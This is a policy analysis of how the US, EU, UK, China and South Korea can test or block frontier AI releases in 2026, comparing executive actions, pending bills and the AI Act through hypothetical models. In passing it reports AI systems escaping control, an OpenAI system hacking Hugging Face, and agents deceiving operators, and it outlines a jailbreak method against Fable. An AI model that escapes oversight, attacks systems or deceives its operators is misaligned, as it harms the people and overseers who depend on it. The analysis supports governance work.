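Both bills would make the evaluator harder to abolish and protect companies' secrets from public-records requests, but neither would let it demand a model. The House Science Committee advanced H.R. 9363 on 25 June 2026, the last action listed in *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026). Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

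### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected users access to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then briefly considered some form of government review before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing future models only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026).

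The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was milder. It gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model meets that standard, give officials access to it and work with them to choose "trusted partners" for early access.

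The government can have up to 30 days of access before this partner stage, and the order sets no period between that stage and public release. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry pushed for 14.

The NSA director determines whether a model is covered, but this determination has almost no legal effect. A developer can still release a covered model the same day.

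The order's disclaimer applies only to the section that contains it. It states that "Nothing in this section" authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, so officials cannot cite that section as their authority for a licensing system. Another section preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

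### The interventions of June and July

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter directing it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, describes the letter. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

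The directive restricted access by foreigners. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, because, it said, it had no other way to be sure of complying.

According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

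This account comes from a company with a commercial interest in the outcome, and outsiders cannot check it against the government's evidence. But even if Anthropic is wrong about the jailbreak, more access would not necessarily have prevented the crisis. According to the same account, the US government and the UK AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Officials therefore already had access to the model, but seem to have learned of the weakness only after its release.

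The Commerce Department later lifted the restrictions. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) describes them as temporary and attributes them to a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon rather than to the jailbreak.

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch and said it limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) collects these statements and adds that the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

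### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, although none would alone. In its view, the government now sets the standards for new models, decides who gets them early and chooses when the public may use them. It considers OpenAI's compliance hardly voluntary, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the secrecy and to the lack of any rule to stop a president from favouring a political ally or punishing a critic.

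The government describes the events as separate. The framework is voluntary by its own terms. The letter to Anthropic was an export-control measure taken on national security grounds. Officials made a request to OpenAI, and the company agreed.

Both accounts fit the known facts. OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, whereas a licensing statute would have required it to get approval first. The Center for American Progress infers the threat to OpenAI from the sequence of events and does not report an official making one. Still, a company that expects an export directive if it refuses has much the same choice as one that needs a licence. "De facto licensing" fairly describes how GPT-5.6 reached the public, but one release is weak evidence for a permanent system, and more evidence is hard to gather because the framework is unpublished.

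The legal weakness is easier to see when compared with drug approval, where the statute fixes the grounds for refusal and gives the applicant a hearing. Anthropic got a letter on a Friday evening that did not identify the danger, and OpenAI got no order that it could challenge in court. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

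### How far export controls reach

The Commerce Department can require a licence to export certain goods, software and technical knowledge. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a Biden-era legal survey by the Institute for Law & AI, explains that an "export" can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. For some controls, the department can also tell a single company by letter that a particular activity needs a licence. The letter to Anthropic may have been one of these "is informed" letters.

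These rules are hard to apply to a chatbot because Anthropic's customers send questions to its servers and receive answers, but never a copy of the model. In past advisory opinions, the Commerce Department reasoned that people who only use software on someone else's computers have not received an export of it. The department could still argue that some answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. That argument would support restricting particular answers more easily than banning all access.

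The Commerce Department has had a similar difficulty with computer chips. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the department did not issue an interim rule to address that loophole until November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues.

Export law also restricts access by nationality, which is an odd criterion for a safety measure. If Fable's safeguards were dangerously weak, an American criminal could exploit them as easily as a foreign one. The June directive protected against both only because Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) already advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could comply with the next directive and still serve every American citizen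 in the country.

The power is weakest against models that anyone can download. The Institute for Law & AI says export rules generally do not apply to software that its owner has published without restrictions. Once Northlake had posted Heron's weights online, the department could do little under these rules about further copies.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct parts of American industry for national defence. Section 705, its most useful provision for evaluators, lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden relied on the Act in a 2023 executive order that made developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs, security measures and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

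Section 705 also mentions inspecting a company's property, so a government lawyer could argue that it covers compulsory testing of a model. No president has tried this with AI. Officials have mostly used the section for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, and the Institute for Law & AI considers even Biden's continuing reporting duty unusual by comparison. In any case, the section only allows evaluators to gather information. If they learned that Heron takes over networks, they would need another law to stop its release.

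Another part of the Act lets the president make companies prioritize certain contracts and allocate materials and facilities. In theory, officials could reserve scarce AI chips for developers that met safety conditions, a form of indirect licensing. The Institute for Law & AI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the power and notes that no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Congress must also periodically renew the Act. The long renewal of 2019 expired in September 2025, so officials can now use these powers only under a later extension.

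### The major questions doctrine

If the government tried to turn any of these powers into a standing system of approval, it would face the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applies when an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. The agency must point to clear authorisation from Congress, and a merely plausible reading of a broad phrase is not enough. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the Clean Air Act did not let EPA make power companies shift from coal to other sources. EPA made a similar argument against its own earlier finding when it withdrew from greenhouse gas regulation in 2026.

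The Court has been most suspicious when an agency finds a large new power in an old statute, and when Congress has considered granting that power but has not done so. Both would be true of a licensing system for frontier AI built on the Defense Production Act. The Act does not mention licensing software, and several bills before Congress would create an approval requirement. The Institute for Law & AI reached much the same conclusion about existing powers in general, giving a "short answer" of "no" to whether they can support a full system of tracking and licensing.

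The June directive would be harder to attack on this ground. It concerned one company for a limited time, and export law exists to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. In 2018 Congress specifically told the executive branch to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It also exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging agency action, so companies have fewer claims to bring.

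Courts have not settled how the major questions doctrine applies to national security. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that a statute on international economic emergencies did not let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The dissenters argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. A developer that challenged a second directive like Anthropic's would therefore have a better chance arguing about the meaning of "export" than about major questions. The major questions argument would be much stronger if officials began to demand approval for every release, including releases to Americans.

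### The European procedure

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has clearer authority. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission so decides. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is presumed to have these capabilities, but a model trained with less can also qualify.

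Suppose that Northlake used 3 × 10^25 operations to train Heron. Under Article 52, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, Northlake can argue that Heron's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it presents no systemic risk. Northlake must substantiate this argument, and if the Commission is not persuaded, Heron remains classified as a model with systemic risk. Northlake might have a case if Heron wrote poor code and failed most reasoning tests despite its expensive training, but not if Heron could take over company networks.

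Classification does not block a release. Under Article 55, Northlake must evaluate Heron (including by adversarial testing), reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Northlake can do the evaluation itself, since the Act does not require an outside evaluator.

A panel of independent experts, established under Article 68, also supports the Commission. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The Commission can act without an alert and is not bound by one, whereas American drug enforcement authorities are bound by the scientific findings that health officials send them.

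Article 92 gives the AI Office the power, which CAISI lacks, to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether the developer is complying with the Act when documents alone are not enough. The Commission can require access through the developer's normal interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the possible fine. The June letter to Anthropic did not have to meet a similar standard, and the company did not know what it was accused of.

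If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce it. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can turn any promises the developer makes there into binding commitments.

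Under the Act, a restriction or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Act does not define how dangerous a model must be or expressly require a completed evaluation first. European courts would probably expect good evidence for such a severe step, under the general principle that official measures must be proportionate. But the Act still gives the Commission much more choice about the consequence than the Heron statute gave its agency.

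The duties on developers began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The powers in Articles 90 to 93, and the power to fine, began in August 2026. The Commission has had only four months to use Articles 92 and 93, so it has yet to establish how much evidence it will want before it restricts a model.

### Designating a model below the threshold

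American bills tend to use higher compute thresholds than the EU, and the European Commission can designate smaller models directly, as CSIS notes. This power matters more as developers learn to get the same capabilities from less computation.

Suppose that Northlake later releases a more efficient model, Wren, which it trained with 4 × 10^24 operations. That is two-fifths of the threshold, so no presumption applies. Wren writes, translates and programs, and outside researchers report that it takes over their test network in a quarter of attempts. About 12,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it.

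The Commission would first have to establish that Wren is a general-purpose model. That would be easy because Wren can perform a wide range of tasks, whereas a program that could only break into networks would fall outside this part of the Act. Northlake might already have a duty to notify, because a model that matches the most advanced ones has high-impact capabilities however little computation went into it. Northlake would probably reply that Wren is behind the best models on most tasks.

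The scientific panel could then send an alert based on the researchers' results, or the Commission could open the matter itself. The Commission can ask Northlake for documents and test results under Article 91. Compelling a test is harder at this stage, because the Article 92 power to investigate systemic risks covers models already in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission is still deciding whether Wren belongs there. If Northlake's documents were insufficient, the Commission could instead use its power to check compliance, for instance with the duty to notify. It could also buy access to Wren like any other customer.

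To designate Wren, the Commission would apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, training data and computation, benchmark performance, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. The annex gives no weights or pass marks, but it presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union, as Wren is. The reports of network takeovers would support the finding on capability. This evidence would probably be enough, although the Commission would have to explain why a model with modest computation and middling general scores has an impact equivalent to that of the largest models.

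Once designated, Wren would be subject to the same duties as Heron, and the AI Office could test it under Article 92 to investigate systemic risks. Northlake could ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons. It could keep selling Wren in the meantime, so a mistaken designation would be less damaging than a mistaken refusal under an approval rule. However, a dangerous model could also stay on sale throughout the inquiry.

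### Britain, China and South Korea

Few governments have a settled way to control the release of models. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Using public information up to August 2026, it found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling deployment. Most countries were better prepared institutionally than in technical evaluation or verification.

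The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory powers, so its findings have no legal effect on a release, even when a developer has given it early access.

China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that covers most general chatbots. Formally this is only a filing, but companies generally wait for regulators to accept it before they launch. The assessment is mainly about what a model says. Under the technical standard that companies follow, they ask the model a large set of questions and check how often it produces prohibited content. The process therefore reveals little about whether a model can take over a network, and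 the measures do not apply to models that companies keep for internal use.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and to report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate violations and order a company to stop or correct them. It does not approve models before release, and the Act encourages but does not require certification of AI systems.

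## The case for approval by a public body before release

Government evaluators in the United States cannot keep a frontier model off the market, even if they find it dangerous. In an August 2026 memo, the think tank Third Way argues that Congress should require every frontier model to pass an independent review before release. Many other groups and legislators want compulsory testing, but few would require an official's approval for each release.

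### Why supporters want a public body to decide

The most common argument is that developers should not judge their own products. A company that has spent heavily on a training run and expects a rival to launch next month has an incentive to read a borderline test result generously. Often it also wrote the standard. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that there are no standards if companies can define safety on their own terms. Three states require developers to publish safety frameworks, but the group says these laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. Developers can also revise their commitments at will.

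Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, made a similar case to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accused AI companies of not being fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control. They asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards".

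Third Way compares AI with cars, medicines and nuclear technology, which it says the United States vets before they reach the public. The comparison with cars is weak because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the safety regulator mostly checks afterwards. Cars are therefore a precedent for government standards, but not for government approval of each product.

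A second argument is that some tests need secret knowledge. Suppose the NSA knows of an unpublished flaw in the software that controls water-treatment pumps. It can check whether Northlake's model, Heron, finds the flaw without help, but a private tester would not know to look for it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says outside testers lack the security clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. An aide to Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee said in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that testing whether a model can help design a nuclear or biological weapon might need national security expertise, whereas a third party might be well placed to test whether AI agents deceive their operators.

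Evaluators cannot yet readily use the government's secrets because, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements between agencies do not exist in usable form. The institute suggests that creating them may be harder than gathering the intelligence. The argument from secrecy shows only that officials must take part in certain tests, but someone else could still decide what to do about the results.

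The risk of irreversible harm supports giving a public body the power to refuse release. A court can award damages after an attack with a biological weapon, but it cannot undo the attack, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. A two-month delay seems minor compared with possible harm on that scale. But delay can also do harm, for instance by keeping the model from network defenders who could have used it. Third Way concedes that agencies like the FDA can take years to act, while developers release new models every few months. It would therefore give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, and put a time limit on any decision to block a model.

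Third Way also argues that the government already has a veto and uses it badly. By its account, the June directive against Anthropic followed a jailbreak that another company discovered and reported to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. The government issued no order against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Third Way considers similarly capable. A statute would at least require officials to apply the same test to both companies, but it would not remove the temptation to favour one. Third Way accepts that a future White House could abuse a formal power over releases.

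### Who would test and who would block

Third Way is open to review by either CAISI or government-licensed private evaluators. In either case, it wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, up from about $15 million now. It criticises the current bills on private evaluators because they don't require anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model.

Americans for Responsible Innovation has changed its emphasis. In May 2026 it urged the Trump administration to screen models before release and deny government contracts to developers whose models failed, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. CAISI would have led work on the requirements, and a new Commerce Department office would have enforced them.

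The group's later blueprint proposes oversight similar to bank supervision. Government examiners would continuously monitor each large developer, checking whether it follows its safety framework and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. Private verifiers might eventually help check that developers follow their frameworks, but only the government could ever judge the frameworks against federal standards or impose binding consequences.

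Under this blueprint, a developer would have to state in its framework when it would stop development or deployment, but it would not need a licence for each model. If officials disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, work would halt until the dispute was resolved. The government could also issue emergency orders, subject to prompt court review.

The blueprint covers models that a company uses only internally, which a rule about public release would miss. The coalition letter likewise asks for more examination of models before internal or external deployment. The concern has a precedent in July 2026, when an OpenAI system hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The letter also calls for compulsory independent audits but does not name an auditor or ask for a licence before release.

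Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on 7 October 2026 under which NIST would set standards and both government and third parties would test models continuously. Independent auditors would verify that a developer met the standards before it released a model, according to MeriTalk. The framework contains no bill text and does not yet settle what would happen to a model that failed this check. A committee aide told Roll Call that the means of enforcement would emerge in later discussions.

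Her framework may still matter more than the others. Roll Call wrote in October that she could return as committee chair if Democrats won the Senate in the midterms, and Lau and colleagues have since reported that the party will control both chambers in the next Congress. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored S. 3952, a bill under which NIST would only develop voluntary practices.

Policy groups also disagree about whether governments would need private testers. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that governments usually turn to private assessors when there is too much work for officials. With roughly five frontier developers, officials could do the work themselves, perhaps sooner and with fewer conflicts of interest. Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that government should start without private testers, but expects the number of developers, models and risks to outgrow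 the government's staff.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the best-known of the compulsory testing bills, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), in September 2025. Its text provides for testing but not for any approval. However, Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that developers would have to submit information about their models to the Energy Department for "testing and approval", and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* refers to "pre-market approvals".

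Section 3 covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Heron, which Northlake trained with 3 × 10^25, falls outside the bill even though it can take over company networks. The Secretary of Energy could propose another definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. That keeps an important choice with Congress, but it also means the law would adapt slowly when developers learn to get dangerous capabilities from less computation.

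Suppose Northlake trains a larger model, Osprey, with 2 × 10^26 operations. Under section 4, the company must take part in the Energy Department's evaluation programme and, on request, hand over Osprey's code, training data, weights and other technical details. It may not deploy Osprey or publish its weights unless it complies. Breaking either rule costs at least $1 million a day.

In the tests described in Section 5, the department would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. The department would then give Northlake a formal report on the risks and safety measures it had identified.

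The bill does not make release depend on what that report contains. If the testers concluded that Osprey could disable a power grid, Northlake could still release the model the day it received the report, provided it had cooperated. The bill does not require officials to make any finding before release, and it gives no one an express power to refuse.

A Secretary might try to read such a power into the word "participate", which the bill does not define. The Secretary could claim that a developer that launches before testing ends has not participated, or could send a new request for data the day before launch. Since the bill sets no time limit for testing, this reading would let the Secretary delay a release indefinitely. A court would probably expect Congress to grant such a large power more clearly.

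The bill's stated purpose is to collect evidence for Congress. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including certification procedures and licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years. Hawley said the tests would leave Congress and the public "better informed about potential risks". In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, welcomed the bill as "disclosure before deployment" but regretted that it did not also require disclosure before training or internal use. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action after the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

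### Warner's bill

U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July 2026. The bill would require a developer to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The developer would also have to list the model in a public registry at NIST. This bill, too, would not require approval before release.

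The bill defines a frontier model by its performance, or potential performance after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new board at NIST would develop a process for deciding which capabilities qualify. Because the bill has no compute threshold, it could cover Heron and even the smaller Wren. But Northlake would first have to decide whether each model is dangerous enough to submit to the NSA, so the developer would still make part of the judgment. If it wrongly decided not to submit a model, NIST could refer the company to the Attorney General, but the model would already be on sale.

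After testing, the NSA would share guidance for "voluntary vendor actions". Northlake could ignore it and release Heron on the twenty-second day. The release would not depend on any finding by the agency, which has no express power to refuse it.

The penalty clause makes this less clear than it should be. A developer that fails to give access on time pays at least $100,000 for each day that its model is available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance". Read literally, this means that if Northlake gave access only ten days before release, its fine would grow until the NSA sent the guidance, so the amount would depend partly on the agency's speed. A developer that gave access on time has not broken the rule and should owe nothing, even if no guidance ever arrives. Before suing, the Attorney General must give an offender seven days to withdraw the model and hand it to the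 NSA.

Warner has also introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

### The Gottheimer–Lawler bill

The American AI Security Act comes closest to an approval rule. Rep. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. Gottheimer had already rejected the voluntary approach in June, in his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026). He accepted that "good actors" had worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but wrote that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm".

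According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified version, developers would give the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment.

The NSA would examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This is a question about capability, much like the one in the Heron example. The agency would not certify the model as safe in general, and it would have no reason to ask whether the model gives bad medical advice.

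The NSA could refuse a release through its recommendations, because the developer would generally have to implement them before deployment. If the agency recommended a better filter, Northlake could install one and proceed, but a recommendation to keep Heron off the market until someone invents better safeguards would amount to refusing the release. A final statute would need to state whether the NSA may make that kind of recommendation and who decides whether the developer has done enough to comply.

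| Bill | What officials must find before release | Who can refuse | If the review is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal | Nothing | No one expressly, though a developer that does not cooperate may not release | The bill sets no time limit for tests and does not clearly forbid release |
| Warner | Nothing | No one expressly | The developer may release 21 days after giving access |
| Gottheimer–Lawler | Whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help make certain weapons | The NSA, through its recommendations | The developer may release after 30 days, or 60 with an extension |

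### One release under the deadline rule

Suppose the Gottheimer–Lawler bill is law and covers Heron. Northlake gives the NSA the model and all the required documents on 1 March, and the first 30 days end on 31 March. By then the evaluators have established that Heron can take over a defended network, but they have not finished testing its safeguards. The agency uses its single extension, which moves the deadline to 30 April.

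On 20 April the NSA finishes and recommends that Northlake offer Heron's network-attack functions only to verified security firms and monitor sessions for signs of an intrusion. The company needs three weeks to do this and releases Heron on 11 May. The deadline applies to the NSA's work but not to those three weeks. The release could be delayed further if the agency must also inspect the changes, but if Northlake only has to declare that it has made them, the company is left to judge its own product.

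Now suppose the NSA's evaluators are busy with other models. They have the same worrying results from the network test by 31 March and take the same extension, but do not finish the review by 30 April. Northlake may then release Heron on 1 May, ten days earlier than in the first case and without either safeguard, because the agency missed its deadline.

Several such cases could arise at once. If five developers submit models on the same day, and the NSA has one team that needs 20 days for each, the team would finish the third review on day 60, the fourth on day 80 and the fifth on day 100, so the last two developers could release their models without a completed review. The duty to submit modified versions would lengthen the queue.

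The NSA could avoid an unreviewed release by recommending severe restrictions on day 59, whatever it had learned. The rule would then lead to hasty refusals. To prevent them, the statute could require the agency to support each recommendation with test results, but this would make the deadline harder to meet.

The opposite rule, under which a model stays off the market until officials decide, protects the public when the agency is overworked but lets the agency block a product by doing nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a limited extension as a compromise. Gottheimer and Lawler already include one, but it only postpones the choice, because the law must still set a default for when the extension runs out. It might be better to let trusted defenders use the model after 60 days and delay general release for a further fixed period. That rule would also need a default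 at the end, but fewer models would reach it unreviewed.

### Whether a test without a veto has any force

The Institute for Security and Technology developed its criticism of non-binding tests in a markup of OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026. OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once the agency has enough expertise and staff. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

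The institute says this arrangement is in practice a well-funded government red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) with a duty of disclosure attached. It finds that combining publicity with later liability is workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophic ones. The criticism applies at least as strongly to the Hawley–Blumenthal and Warner bills, which, unlike OpenAI's proposal, do not require the developer to publish the findings.

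Government testing has some value even without the power to block a release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would entitle officials to examine models before release, which they can now do only with the developer's permission. A company that ignored a clear government warning would also find it harder to persuade a jury, an insurer or Congress that it had been careful. These pressures work best when the company expects to survive long enough to face them and the harm is small enough for it to pay for. They would do little to stop a reckless developer from releasing a model that could help start an epidemic, the case that supporters of approval care about most.

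Gottheimer and Lawler answer the objection only for reviews that finish on time. Their bill needs a well-staffed evaluator more than OpenAI's blueprint does, because the public loses a binding decision if a review under the bill misses its deadline, whereas reviews under the blueprint produce only advice.

### Commerce, Energy or the NSA

A security agency is an awkward choice to issue a public certificate. Third Way wants the process to be as transparent as practicable, but the NSA keeps its methods secret, so customers might never find out what it had tested before passing Heron. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. One of its jobs is to exploit weaknesses in foreign computer systems, so a model that endangers the public by finding new weaknesses would be useful to the agency. Even if its evaluators behaved impeccably, foreign customers might suspect that it had kept some of Heron's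 discoveries to itself.

The NSA's expertise is also narrower than the scope of the Gottheimer–Lawler review. The agency knows a great deal about breaking into networks, but it would have to borrow specialists to judge whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

The Energy Department has some of those specialists, as well as powerful computers and long experience with classified research at its nuclear weapons laboratories. Biometric Update expects civil-liberties advocates and industry to question why an energy agency should control the release of software. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill makes the department a worse fit because it would require the department to assess harm to labour markets and civil liberties, subjects in which a weapons laboratory has no special expertise.

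The Department of Commerce is the most natural public body to decide whether a model can be released. Within the department, CAISI has already evaluated dozens of models, and NIST has long experience writing technical standards. But CAISI has little money, and it would depend on other agencies for classified information and for people cleared to use it. The department also exists partly to promote American business, so it may be reluctant to hold back a valuable product.

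The objection to the NSA is therefore a good reason to separate testing from certification. The bills already divide some of the work. Gottheimer and Lawler assign the regulations to Commerce and the review to the NSA, while Warner puts the registry at NIST. Congress could also have the NSA send its technical findings to Commerce, which would decide on the release and publish its reasons. The Energy Department could do the same for nuclear and biological tests. The statute would have to give Commerce staff access to the evidence behind each finding so that they could judge it for themselves. Commerce could then announce that Heron can take over a defended network and may be sold only to verified security firms, without revealing the water-pump flaw that helped the NSA discover this capability.

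## The case for private evaluators licensed by government

Supporters of licensed private evaluators agree with supporters of a public approver that developers should not judge their own products, and that elected governments should decide how much risk the public has to bear. But they doubt that an agency could write good tests for frontier models and keep them up to date. It would have to compete with AI companies for engineers while paying civil-service salaries, and it might need a formal rule-making whenever a method became outdated. Private bodies can pay more and hire faster. Supporters also argue that if several of them compete, each has a reason to develop better tests than its rivals.

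### From regulatory markets to verification organisations

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, proposed this division of labour in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In a regulatory market, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it, and requires companies to buy regulatory services from one. Companies may pick the cheapest or least disruptive regulator, but the government checks each regulator's results and can revoke its licence if its clients miss the target.

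The 2019 paper used the example of commercial drones. Attackers might fool a drone's AI models with doctored inputs, so a government could cap the number of serious incidents per million flights. One private regulator might inspect manufacturers' software while another paid hackers to attack it. Officials would not need to know in advance which method worked better, because the incident figures would show whose clients were safer.

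An independent verification organization (IVO) usually has less power than these private regulators, because it mostly examines a company and reports, whereas they would make rules for their clients. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis of the June 2026 draft bill, describes policymakers as increasingly interested in independent verification as a middle ground between company self-assessment and direct government review.

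The argument about hiring is weaker than it first appears. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. A private body could outbid an agency for these people, but some would be assessing their former colleagues. A government might also manage without private help while there are only about five frontier developers, as the Institute for Security and Technology has argued.

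### Whom the FRONTIER Act would assess

The most detailed federal version is H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. Its five original cosponsors included the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Another cosponsor, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, said the bill would focus on only a handful of companies.

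The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies developers by revenue and AI spending as well as computation. A "large frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and over the previous 36 months has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. This auditor does not need a federal licence. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed IVO.

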